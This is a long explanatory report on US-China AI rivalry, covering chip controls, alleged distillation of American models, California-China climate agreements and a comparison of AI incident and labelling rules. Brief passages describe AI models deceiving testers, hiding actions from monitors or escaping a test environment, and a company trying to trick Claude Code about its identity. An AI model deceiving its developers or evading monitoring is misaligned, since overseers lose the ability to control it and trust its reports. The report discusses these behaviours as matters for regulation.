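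Under the new policy, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of the Commerce Department's export bureau had pressed staff to approve the exports faster. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the chips. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The chips were the best that Washington was willing to license, and Nvidia's top products remained unavailable to Chinese buyers.

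### How companies get round them

For years American rules mostly let Chinese companies rent time on advanced chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's new rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to end this, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Enforcing it will be harder than stopping shipments of chips, because rented computing leaves no goods for customs officers to inspect, and the operator of a data centre in Malaysia may know its customer only as a company in Singapore.

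Smuggling is a cruder way to obtain chips. Stewart describes an Epoch analysis of trade records from April 2024 to June 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is the price range of AI servers. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap equals roughly 21,000 to 40,000 servers. Mismatched trade records are common and can have innocent causes, so Epoch treats the figures as consistent with smuggling but not as proof of it.

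### China's own controls

China also restricts the trade. In 2025 its regulators discouraged large technology companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have. That year Beijing also limited exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, but suspended the broadest limits after Trump and Xi met in the autumn.

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on AI itself. Their draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of technologies under export control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions models, agents and computing clusters. The catalogue bans some exports and requires official permission for others. The proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, government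 or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports.

The draft distinguishes between using a model and receiving it. A customer in San Francisco may still send questions to DeepSeek's servers through its website, its app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Running a Chinese model on servers outside China, which an open-weight release makes possible, counts as an export if the model contains restricted technology. A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration for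 releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing therefore does not seem to want the releases to end, but a Californian startup that counts on the next version of Kimi or Qwen may come to depend on a Chinese official's consent.

### Do the controls preserve the American lead?

The best evidence that the chip controls hurt the companies they target comes from those companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese buyers have since paid for smuggled servers, rented machines abroad and bought billions of dollars' worth of an Nvidia chip that is no longer the company's best. They would be unlikely to do this if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

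Compute also matters after training. A country with more of it can run more copies of a model, serve more customers and try more research ideas. Two countries could have equally good models but very unequal numbers of AI agents at work. Benchmark scores and the gaps in months given above do not measure these differences.

Critics of the controls, most prominently Huang, argue that they create a market for Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese cloud company that could buy Nvidia's chips freely would have little reason to struggle with Huawei's less mature software. Once it has rewritten its programs for Huawei's chips, it is unlikely to see much reason to return to Nvidia. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that to "concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. The controls may also have led Chinese laboratories to use computing power more sparingly. Bloomberg Intelligence's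 analysts describe American developers as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips and Chinese developers as taking a leaner approach. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

China's draft catalogue gives the critics some support. It includes methods for designing AI chips with stacked layers, which suggests that the government thinks these methods are worth protecting. Global Times quotes Chinese analysts as saying that the country used to rely on foreign technology and now both imports and exports technology.

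But it is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. The Chinese government made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the main American controls, and its officials discouraged purchases from Nvidia even when the United States allowed them. Chinese factories also lack the most precise machines for printing chips, because the only company that makes them, a Dutch one, has never been allowed to sell them to China. Much of the disagreement over the controls is about how long the contest will last. People who expect the next two or three years to decide it can accept a stronger Huawei in 2032 in exchange for a weaker DeepSeek now. Those who expect it to last decades think the controls give the United States only a temporary lead, while Nvidia loses the home market of its largest foreign rival.

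### How distillation works

A Chinese developer that cannot get the best American chips may still be able to learn from the models that run on them, using a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run and keep much of the skill. The dispute is over companies that distil somebody else's model without permission.

The developer first writes many questions in the area it wants to improve, such as 100,000 programming problems. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", often several times each, and stores the answers. It then discards the bad answers, which it can identify by running programs to see whether they work, comparing mathematical answers with known solutions, or having a model grade the rest. Finally, it trains its own model, the "student", to produce the remaining answers. The student predicts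 each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts it wherever its prediction differs from the teacher's answer.

How much the student learns from each answer depends on what the teacher's owner lets people see. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "Something grey howled in the hills, and it was a ...". It gives "wolf" 70 percent, "husky" 20 percent and "coyote" 10 percent. The student currently gives them 40, 40 and 20 percent.

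| | wolf | husky | coyote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student's probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Correction from the full probabilities | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Correction if the teacher writes "wolf" | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Correction if the teacher writes "husky" | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Correction if the teacher writes "coyote" | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The standard training method pushes the student's score for each word up or down in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. With the teacher's full probabilities, one query gives exactly the right correction. With text alone, the developer sees only one word per query, and the method treats that word as if it had a probability of 1. The word is usually "wolf", which pushes the scores in roughly the right direction but too far, and sometimes "coyote", which pushes them in the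 wrong direction. Over many queries, the corrections average +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the same as with the full probabilities. Learning the 70 percent figure to within about five points would take about 100 queries.

Companies that sell access to frontier models mostly return text, or at best the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Some researchers therefore reserve the word "distillation" for cases where the developer has full access to the teacher, the model being copied. Still, text is enough for most commercial purposes. A developer rarely needs exact token probabilities, and a new model can learn a method from a correct program and an explanation of how the teacher arrived at it. This is why American companies often hide their models' full reasoning, and why people who distil the models try to obtain it.

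### What the companies and agencies say they found

Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax while the exchanges were still under way, and that when it released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions by sending requests through other companies' services that hid where the requests came from.

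In September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, the maker of GLM, to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used cloud providers, shared subscriptions and resellers known as "transfer stations", and spread their requests so widely that no single American company could see them all.

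At least one list in the advisory cannot be right as it stands. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but according to Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Perhaps the agencies treated several versions of DeepSeek's models as one, since the company updated both R1 and V3 during 2025. The mistake is a reason to be wary of the advisory's details about which models were used to train which, but it does not show that the campaigns were invented, and Anthropic's account supports much of the rest of the advisory.

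Reuters reported in November 2026, in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals", that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July. The advisory also calls the technique legitimate and useful. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models with it. The Chinese companies are therefore accused mainly of breaking a contract, and of using false accounts to do so.

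### How much of the gap distillation explains

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

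Even a small amount of training data from American models can have a large effect. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so billions of tokens from American models would be well under one percent of the total. But developers first train a model on a huge mass of text and then refine it on a much smaller set of good examples. Distilled answers are most useful in this second stage, which strongly affects how well the model reasons and writes code.

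The advisory says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That was enough time to improve a nearly finished model but hardly enough to build one of that size. Moonshot had to supply the engineers and chips and carry out the first stage of training itself, even if earlier American models had helped.

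The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's poor results at hacking fit the accusation of distillation. K3 would be weak at hacking if it had learned mostly from models that refuse to help customers write attacks, but also if Moonshot had concentrated on coding and web design, which its customers pay for, and had not trained it for hacking. The blogger scaling01 noticed that Chinese models have gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, and lists distillation as one possible reason. Other possible reasons are that following is easier than leading, and that developers can aim at the public tests in the index. The blogger's estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models is three to four times larger on Epoch's broader index, where aiming at a few tests helps less. This suggests that part of the apparent catching up comes from the choice of tests,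 so distillation need not explain all of it.

The evidence that the copying happened is much better than the evidence of how much it helped. Measuring its effect would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, which nobody outside the companies can do, so calling its contribution "core" is a guess.

### The companies' bans on Chinese customers

OpenAI and Anthropic have never offered their services in mainland China, and OpenAI began blocking API requests from there in July 2024. A Chinese company could still sign up through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed that route, at least on paper, by barring any organisation controlled by companies from China or other unsupported countries, wherever it operates. This includes organisations more than 50 percent owned by such companies, directly or indirectly.

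Anthropic's rule depends on who controls the customer. A Singapore company wholly owned by a Beijing parent may not use Claude, even if none of its staff have been to China, but a Palo Alto startup with a Chinese fund as a minority investor normally may. The policy does not bar a Chinese engineer at an American company from using Claude. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave national security as its reason, and it also has a commercial interest in not helping to train its competitors' models.

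The bans are only as effective as a company's ability to identify its customers. The three agencies advise American developers to share what they know about suspicious accounts and to make their models' answers to suspected distillers subtly worse. But a university laboratory that sends a million unusual questions for a legitimate study could be mistaken for a distiller and receive worse answers without knowing it. According to the advisory, MiniMax had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own everyday software work, and had tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

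## Agreements between California's government and China

California's government has little say over chips or AI models, but for more than a decade it has dealt directly with Chinese ministries, provinces and cities, mostly on air pollution and climate change.

Governor Jerry Brown's trip to China in April 2013 combined subnational diplomacy with two things that people confuse with it, a trade mission and a private contract. In Beijing, Brown signed a memorandum of understanding (2013) with the Ministry of Commerce that set up a working group on trade with six Chinese provinces, regions and cities. This was subnational diplomacy, in which a state government deals with a foreign one. About 90 Californian business and policy leaders joined him on a trade mission, according to the governor's office (2013). Trade missions introduce companies to customers and investors and commit no government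 to anything. Two Californian companies also signed a $20 million deal to treat waste for a Chinese coal and chemical business, according to CalChamber's *2013 China Trade Mission Blog* (2013). That deal was a private contract, which courts can enforce, and the state was not a party to it. Nobody on the trip signed a treaty, since only national governments can make agreements that bind whole countries under international law.

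### What the Constitution allows

Article I, Section 10 of the US Constitution forbids states to enter into any treaty, alliance or confederation. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on States' Power over Foreign Affairs* (2022) explains that its Compact Clause also requires states to get Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. Read literally, the clause covers almost anything a governor might arrange abroad. In practice, states make many agreements with foreign governments and almost never ask Congress for consent, according to the law article *State International Agreements*.

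The courts have also read the clause narrowly. In a 1985 case about two states' banking laws, the Supreme Court doubted that the states had made a compact, because they had set up no joint body, neither law depended on what the other state did, and each state could repeal its law alone. A non-binding MOU is even less like a compact, because neither side gives up any freedom. In 2017, the Congressional Research Service judged that a new memorandum between California and China's Ministry of Science and Technology was unlikely to fall under Section 10 because its terms expressly had no legal force (quoted in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Can't Go It Alone*).

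The federal government's power over foreign affairs separately limits state laws, even when the state has made no agreement with a foreign government. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies bidding for state contracts if they did business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions on Burma and let the president adjust them, and the state law reduced that flexibility.

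The Supreme Court went further in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). A California law required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim on them. Insurers that refused could lose their licence. But the president had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary international process. Neither an act of Congress nor the agreement with Germany expressly forbade California's law, but the Court struck it down, by five votes to four, because it conflicted with the president's policy.

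Both laws put pressure on companies. A court would find little to strike down in an MOU about seminars, because it puts no pressure on anyone. But if California passed a law to carry out an MOU, and that law obstructed a president's China policy, the state could lose again as it did in *Garamendi*.

The first Trump administration tested these limits on [23 October 2019](), when it sued California over an agreement with Quebec that linked their carbon markets, letting companies in one use permits from the other. A federal trial judge ruled for California in 2020, and the Biden administration dropped the appeal. The agreement survived even though it had far more practical effect than any of California's memorandums with China, but only a trial court upheld it, and the partner was a friendly Canadian province.

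No court has ruled on the Chinese memorandums. In August 2026 four Republicans in Congress asked the Justice Department and the State Department to investigate them and to consider suing the state, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek probe into California-China ties* (2026). Hu Dingkun, a commentator in China's official *Science and Technology Daily*, replied in September that the memorandums are not binding and that New York, Oregon and other states have similar ones with European governments. This is a good answer on the Compact Clause. The letter from Senator Rick Scott and colleagues (2026) also charges that California is intruding on the president's conduct of foreign policy. Hu's reply answers that charge less well, because under *Garamendi* whether a state is intruding depends partly on what the president's policy is.

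### The record since 2013

GO-Biz, the state's business development office, lists 30 agreements with Chinese bodies from 2013 to 2023 in *International Diplomacy*. The count is rough because some entries look like duplicates, one partner is a state-owned power company, and the list omits a 2013 memorandum with the National Development and Reform Commission that the lawmakers cite in their letter. The list includes agreements with other partners from 2025 but none with China after 2023. California still signs agreements with foreign partners, including two environmental memorandums with Mexican authorities in the first week of December 2026, according to the Governor of California's *California deepens its climate cooperation with Mexico through two new partnerships* (2026).

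Six of the 30 agreements date from 2023. California signed the memorandum with Hainan (2023) in Sacramento in August, and signed the other five during Newsom's visit to China in October, with the National Development and Reform Commission, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Beijing and Shanghai. According to the state's own account, *What Governor Newsom's Trip to China Accomplished*, Newsom was the first American governor to visit in more than four years, and the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, joined some of the meetings. The visit therefore had Washington's support, unlike Brown's in 2017.

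The California-China Climate Institute at the University of California, Berkeley, handles much of the routine work. Brown and Xie Zhenhua, China's former climate envoy, launched it in 2019, and Newsom later gave it a basis in state law. The memorandums with Hainan, Shanghai and the national planners all name it as a point of contact for California. The institute has climate specialists and can keep working when governors change.

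### What California and Shanghai promised each other

The California Air Resources Board's *Memorandum of Understanding on Enhancing Cooperation on Climate and Environment* (2023), its agreement with Shanghai's environment bureau, opens with targets that each side had already set for itself and did not promise to the other. Shanghai aims to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 70 percent from 2005 levels by 2030, and California aims for all new cars sold there to be zero-emission by 2035.

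The commitments in the agreements were modest and nearly identical. Each agreement named a point of contact to handle messages and agencies to draw up a joint action plan. The agreements listed activities that the parties "may" carry out, such as sharing experience of policies, holding annual meetings, exchanging visits and running a pilot project. Each party pays its own costs, and all of the work depends on available money and staff.

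The clause on legal force closely matches the features that the Supreme Court looked for in 1985. Neither side's pledges depend on what the other does, each keeps full discretion over how to carry them out, and either may withdraw and need only try to give 30 days' notice. The memorandum runs for four years from 29 October 2023, so Newsom's successor will have to decide whether to renew it.

### What came of the agreements

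In March 2024, Californian environment and transport officials visited Shanghai, Hainan and other places to follow up, and the two sides then drew up more detailed working plans. Camacho and Sheehan call the tangible results of these memorandums "somewhat unclear".

In its account of Newsom's trip, the state government credits Californian advice with helping to clean up China's air and says Beijing modelled its air regulations on California's. It also describes talks on carbon markets under a 2022 memorandum with the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, and says China had just announced that it would extend its carbon market to more industries. China had planned that extension years before 2022, and its government had strong reasons of its own to want clean air in the capital. Californian advice may well have helped with the details, since Chinese delegations visited the Air Resources Board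 many times a year. The state also says that officials from Shanghai saw ships plugged into shore power at Long Beach in 2005, eight years before the first agreement on its list, and that Shanghai's port later adopted the practice.

BYD's factory in Lancaster, north of Los Angeles, is the most concrete result that people attribute to these contacts. BYD, an electric vehicle maker from Shenzhen, opened it in 2013 as its first American plant. Camacho and Sheehan write that Brown prepared the deal on one of his trips to China, and that Lancaster's mayor, Rex Parris, then courted the company. The factory has given hundreds of Californians experience building and maintaining electric buses, but it has faced scrutiny over working conditions. In January 2025 the city council approved an expansion that could produce up to 4,000 electric school buses a year, with a $30 million grant from the California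 Energy Commission.

BYD had opened its North American headquarters in Los Angeles in 2011, and state subsidies gave it a market for its buses. No clause in an MOU led to the factory, but the governor's visits probably helped by showing the company that it was welcome. That welcome would be harder to offer today. CATL, the Chinese battery maker, was reportedly planning an American factory in 2022 but has so far mostly licensed its technology to American carmakers.

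### Why none of the agreements covers AI

California has no known agreement on AI with any Chinese government body. Its memorandums with Shanghai, Hainan and the national planners do not mention AI, and neither do its older ones with the ministries of commerce and of science and technology. The state's list of agreements includes none with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services, or with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

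A few agreements come close to covering AI. The 2013 trade memorandum names information technology as a key sector. A memorandum with Jiangsu (2013) from the same trip gives priority to "new generation of information technology", a category in Chinese industrial policy that planners later expanded to include AI. The memorandum with the Ministry of Science and Technology (2017) covers software, but only software that helps cut pollution or advance clean energy. The California Energy Commission also signed a memorandum on clean technology with Beijing's Haidian District (2017), home to Tsinghua University and many of the city's AI companies.

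The agreements include some cooperation on technology. The 2017 agreement with the science ministry provided for a joint investment plan and for help in bringing new products to market. The 2023 texts rely more on meetings and exchanges of policy experience, but the one with the national planners still allows joint research on clean energy, and the one with Guangdong mentions shared investment. They leave out technology with obvious military uses, with good reason. A state cannot waive federal export rules, and California's government has no frontier models of its own to share. Even cooperation on clean technology has become risky. The four lawmakers asked for an export-control review of California's exchanges on batteries, hydrogen and software for managing power grids.

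At the China-California Business Forum in Los Angeles in May 2026, Chinese Consul General Guo Shaochun called for more cooperation in several fields, including AI. The forum brought more than 150 Chinese business leaders and trade officials to the city. Li (2026), in *California's role in cooperation highlighted*, reports warm remarks from the Californian side but no agreement. The forum was a business event, and speeches there do not commit either government to anything.

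### Could California and Shanghai report AI incidents to each other?

Incident reporting is probably the AI subject best suited to a memorandum of understanding. Like cleaner air, a warning about a dangerous failure can help both sides, and it can do so without giving either a better model. California's Office of Emergency Services could sign for the state, since a 2025 state law already requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to it. Shanghai could be the Chinese partner, as it is home to MiniMax, StepFun and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the two governments used their climate memorandum as a template, they might consider clauses such as the following.

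| Clause | Lawful? | Useful? | Politically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and a common form for describing incidents | Yes | Somewhat | Perhaps |
| Yearly exchange of published, anonymous summaries | Yes | Somewhat | Perhaps |
| Named contacts for urgent, voluntary warnings | Probably, unless Washington objects | Yes, in an emergency | Unlikely |
| Exchange of companies' confidential reports | Rarely, without the companies' consent and sometimes an export licence | Very | No |
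| A binding duty to warn within 24 hours | Probably not without Congress's consent | Yes, if both sides kept to it | No |
| A California law requiring companies to report to Shanghai | Almost certainly not | Yes | No |

Shared definitions would make Shanghai's and California's counts of failures comparable. Without them, Shanghai might count only failures that harm the public, while California also counts cases in which a model deceives its testers. Published summaries are lawful because federal export rules generally do not restrict information that is already public. But they would arrive months late and leave out the technical details that another laboratory needs to avoid the same failure.

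The law makes those details hard to share. A report that explains how a model broke out of its test environment may include trade secrets and show how to attack the software meant to contain the model. The federal government would be especially wary of sending such a report to Shanghai, where MiniMax and StepFun are based, because three federal agencies have accused both companies of copying American models.

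Urgent warnings are the hardest case. If an AI agent run by a Shanghai company started breaking into servers in Santa Clara at night, a named contact could save hours. But California's emergency office would still have to call federal agencies, and Shanghai's officials would be unlikely to admit to the problem before Beijing had approved the wording. The national governments have agreed on their own incident channel, and a US president could object that a state channel gave China a second and perhaps conflicting account. The drafters could reduce this risk by requiring California to copy every message to Washington, but Shanghai might not accept that.

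Any such deal would also have limited value because Shanghai's city government has no authority over DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which are based in other cities. Californians would want to hear about incidents at those companies.

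## How California's AI laws compare with China's

California and China each make some AI companies report serious incidents to their own authorities. Both also require marks on AI-generated content and limit what companion chatbots may do with children. These similarities alone do not show that one government copied the other or that the two quietly agreed to act alike.

### Why two sets of rules may look alike

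Convergence happens when governments that face the same problem reach similar answers separately. Borrowing happens when lawmakers take an idea from abroad, whether or not anyone there knows. Coordination requires both sides to agree to adjust their rules to each other's.

Borrowing, convergence and coordination all produce similar rules, so similarity alone does not show which one occurred. The best sign of borrowing is an arbitrary detail, such as a peculiar threshold, that appears in both laws, because two governments are unlikely to choose it independently. Officials sometimes say that they used a foreign model, and dates can rule out copying in one direction. Convergence should leave evidence of domestic origins, such as a local scandal, an older rule or a group that pressed for the law. Coordination requires contact between people with power over the rules, and it would probably produce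 a joint text, shared definitions or a clause that depends on what the other side does.

### Which Chinese documents bind

California's rules on these subjects are ordinary statutes. China has no general AI law, although three groups of legal scholars have drafted one. Scholars at Nanjing University released the most recent draft, a 13-page "basic law", in April 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to guard against catastrophes from loss of control, according to the newsletter. The same spring, state media published two articles arguing against passing a comprehensive law yet.

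In the meantime, ministries issue binding "measures" on single topics. Technical guidance comes mostly from a standards committee called TC260, which works closely with the Cyberspace Administration.

| Chinese document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Binding |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | Binding |
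| Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | In force November 2025 | Binding |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Binding, but its article on AI mostly states policy |
| Measures on ethics review of AI research | Issued April 2026 | Binding |
| Measures on human-like interactive services | In force July 2026 | Binding |
| TC260's guide to AI emergency response | September 2025 | Guidance |
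| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance |
| Scholars' drafts of an AI law | Since 2023 | No legal force |

The Cybersecurity Law is the most prominent of these documents but changes the least for AI developers. AI Safety in China judged that the law's amendment gave them no new duties, though it raised the fines for general network security failures.

Discussing an earlier version of the TC260 framework, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the Cyberspace Administration had grown cautious about new binding rules and preferred to keep its influence through yearly guidance. The 2026 companion rule shows that the agency still issues binding rules when a problem is specific enough.

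### Frontier models

Newsom signed California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

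The law has no exemption for foreign developers, but the threshold is high. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. A much larger Chinese model could cross it, and a company like Alibaba would meet the revenue test with sales from its online shops alone.

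A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model proves dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property because the model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaped control. The company must review the plan every year and publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

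SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks. A developer may not punish them for warning the authorities of a specific and substantial danger, and a large developer must give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report a danger to networks and requires officials to keep the person's name confidential, but it has no protections designed for staff at AI laboratories.

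Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns that much in revenue about every eight minutes, so the fine alone will not deter the biggest developers. Publicity may deter them more, because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised. The law does not let officials stop a model's release.

Under China's 2023 measures, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before it opens the service to the public. In practice, this covers nearly every general chatbot. The technical standard for the assessment requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The first group of risks it lists is content that violates "core socialist values". Regulators can order a service that breaks the rules to suspend operation,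 and they can impose fines under other laws. The system also covers privacy and discrimination, but it focuses on controlling speech.

China requires registration only for AI services offered to the public there. A laboratory could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without registering it, whereas SB 53 would require a large developer in California to assess the risks of such use. China's ethics measures partly fill this gap by requiring universities and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before work begins. Some high-risk projects also need a further expert review.

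The Chinese text closest in subject to SB 53, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is only guidance. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 under the Cyberspace Administration's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns that models may deceive their testers, hide their abilities or disobey instructions, and that AI could improve itself faster than people can foresee. It says AI should stay under human control at all times and calls for common principles on catastrophic risks. It also treats foreign export controls as a safety risk, which no Californian law does, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

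The governments of California and China worry about some of the same AI catastrophes, but their legal requirements differ. California requires large developers to disclose their plans for catastrophic risk and does not regulate chatbots' political answers. China requires developers to control those answers, but for now it mostly just advises them on catastrophic risk.

### Incident reporting

China's cybersecurity incident rules set reporting deadlines in hours. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), they apply to Chinese and foreign network operators in the country once an incident reaches the third of four grades of severity. A leak of more than one million people's personal information meets that threshold, as do direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Older laws already included the basic duty to report, and the new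 measures mainly fill in the details, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025).

According to the Chinese cyberspace regulator's published questions and answers, an ordinary company has four hours to report an incident to the regulator's provincial office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report to the police and the department that supervises their sector. Companies face heavier punishment if they report late, falsely or not at all and serious harm follows. Those that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may escape punishment.

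SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents cover four events: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model's use of deception to escape its developer's monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

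Suppose a Hangzhou company offers the same model in China and California, keeps the model's weights secret, and meets both of SB 53's size tests. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its engineers discover a break-in.

| What the engineers discover | Whom to tell in China | Whom to tell in California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders copied the weights and two million Chinese users' personal records; nobody is hurt | Zhejiang's cyberspace office by 1 p.m., and the police promptly because of the suspected crime | Nobody |
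| The same, and the system counts as critical infrastructure | The supervising department and the police by 10 a.m. | Nobody |
| Three weeks later, criminals use the stolen model to disable equipment in a Fresno hospital, and a patient dies | Nobody new, unless systems in China suffer too | The Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; the police or another authority within 24 hours if more lives are in danger |
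| In a separate case, the model hides its actions from the company's monitors during internal use and makes a catastrophe much more likely | Probably nobody, if no network or data has suffered | The Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |

California's older data-breach law could also apply. If the intruders took Californian users' passwords, the company would have to tell those users within 30 days.

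The theft shows a weakness in SB 53. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best model in the world, the law would not require a report until someone was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that includes property damage, but that definition does not apply to the duty to report. China has the opposite weakness, because its rules focus on damaged networks and leaked data and could miss a model that has deceived its developer.

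Neither side's rules require anyone to warn the other country. After weighing trade secrets and national security, Californian officials may pass a report to the federal government, which could then decide whether to tell Beijing. SB 53 is entirely a public safety measure. China's rules mainly protect networks and the state, but they also help control speech, because a hacked website that spreads illegal information can count as an incident.

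### Labels on AI-generated content

*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in the autumn of 2025, including SB 53. The state's main labelling law, SB 942, was enacted a year earlier and applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make, offer users the option of a visible mark, and provide a free tool that checks whether something came from their system. The hidden mark records the company, the system and the time of creation. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation. A later law postponed the start to 2 August 2026 and requires large online platforms to look for such marks and show people what they find, starting in 2027.

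China's labelling measures, which took effect eleven months earlier, also combine visible and hidden marks, and they cover text as well. They require a visible label where content could mislead people, while California lets the user decide whether to include one. Platforms must already check for hidden marks, and people who post AI-generated material must declare it. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws.

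California and China both want people to know when a picture is fake, but they treat the person who made it differently. A Chinese user may ask for a copy without a visible label after accepting responsibility for it, and the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Investigators can use that record to trace fraudsters or people who make political jokes. California forbids companies to keep personal information about people who use their tools for checking whether a picture is fake. California's rules are aimed more at consumer protection, while China's also serve its long campaign against what officials call rumours.

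### Companion chatbots

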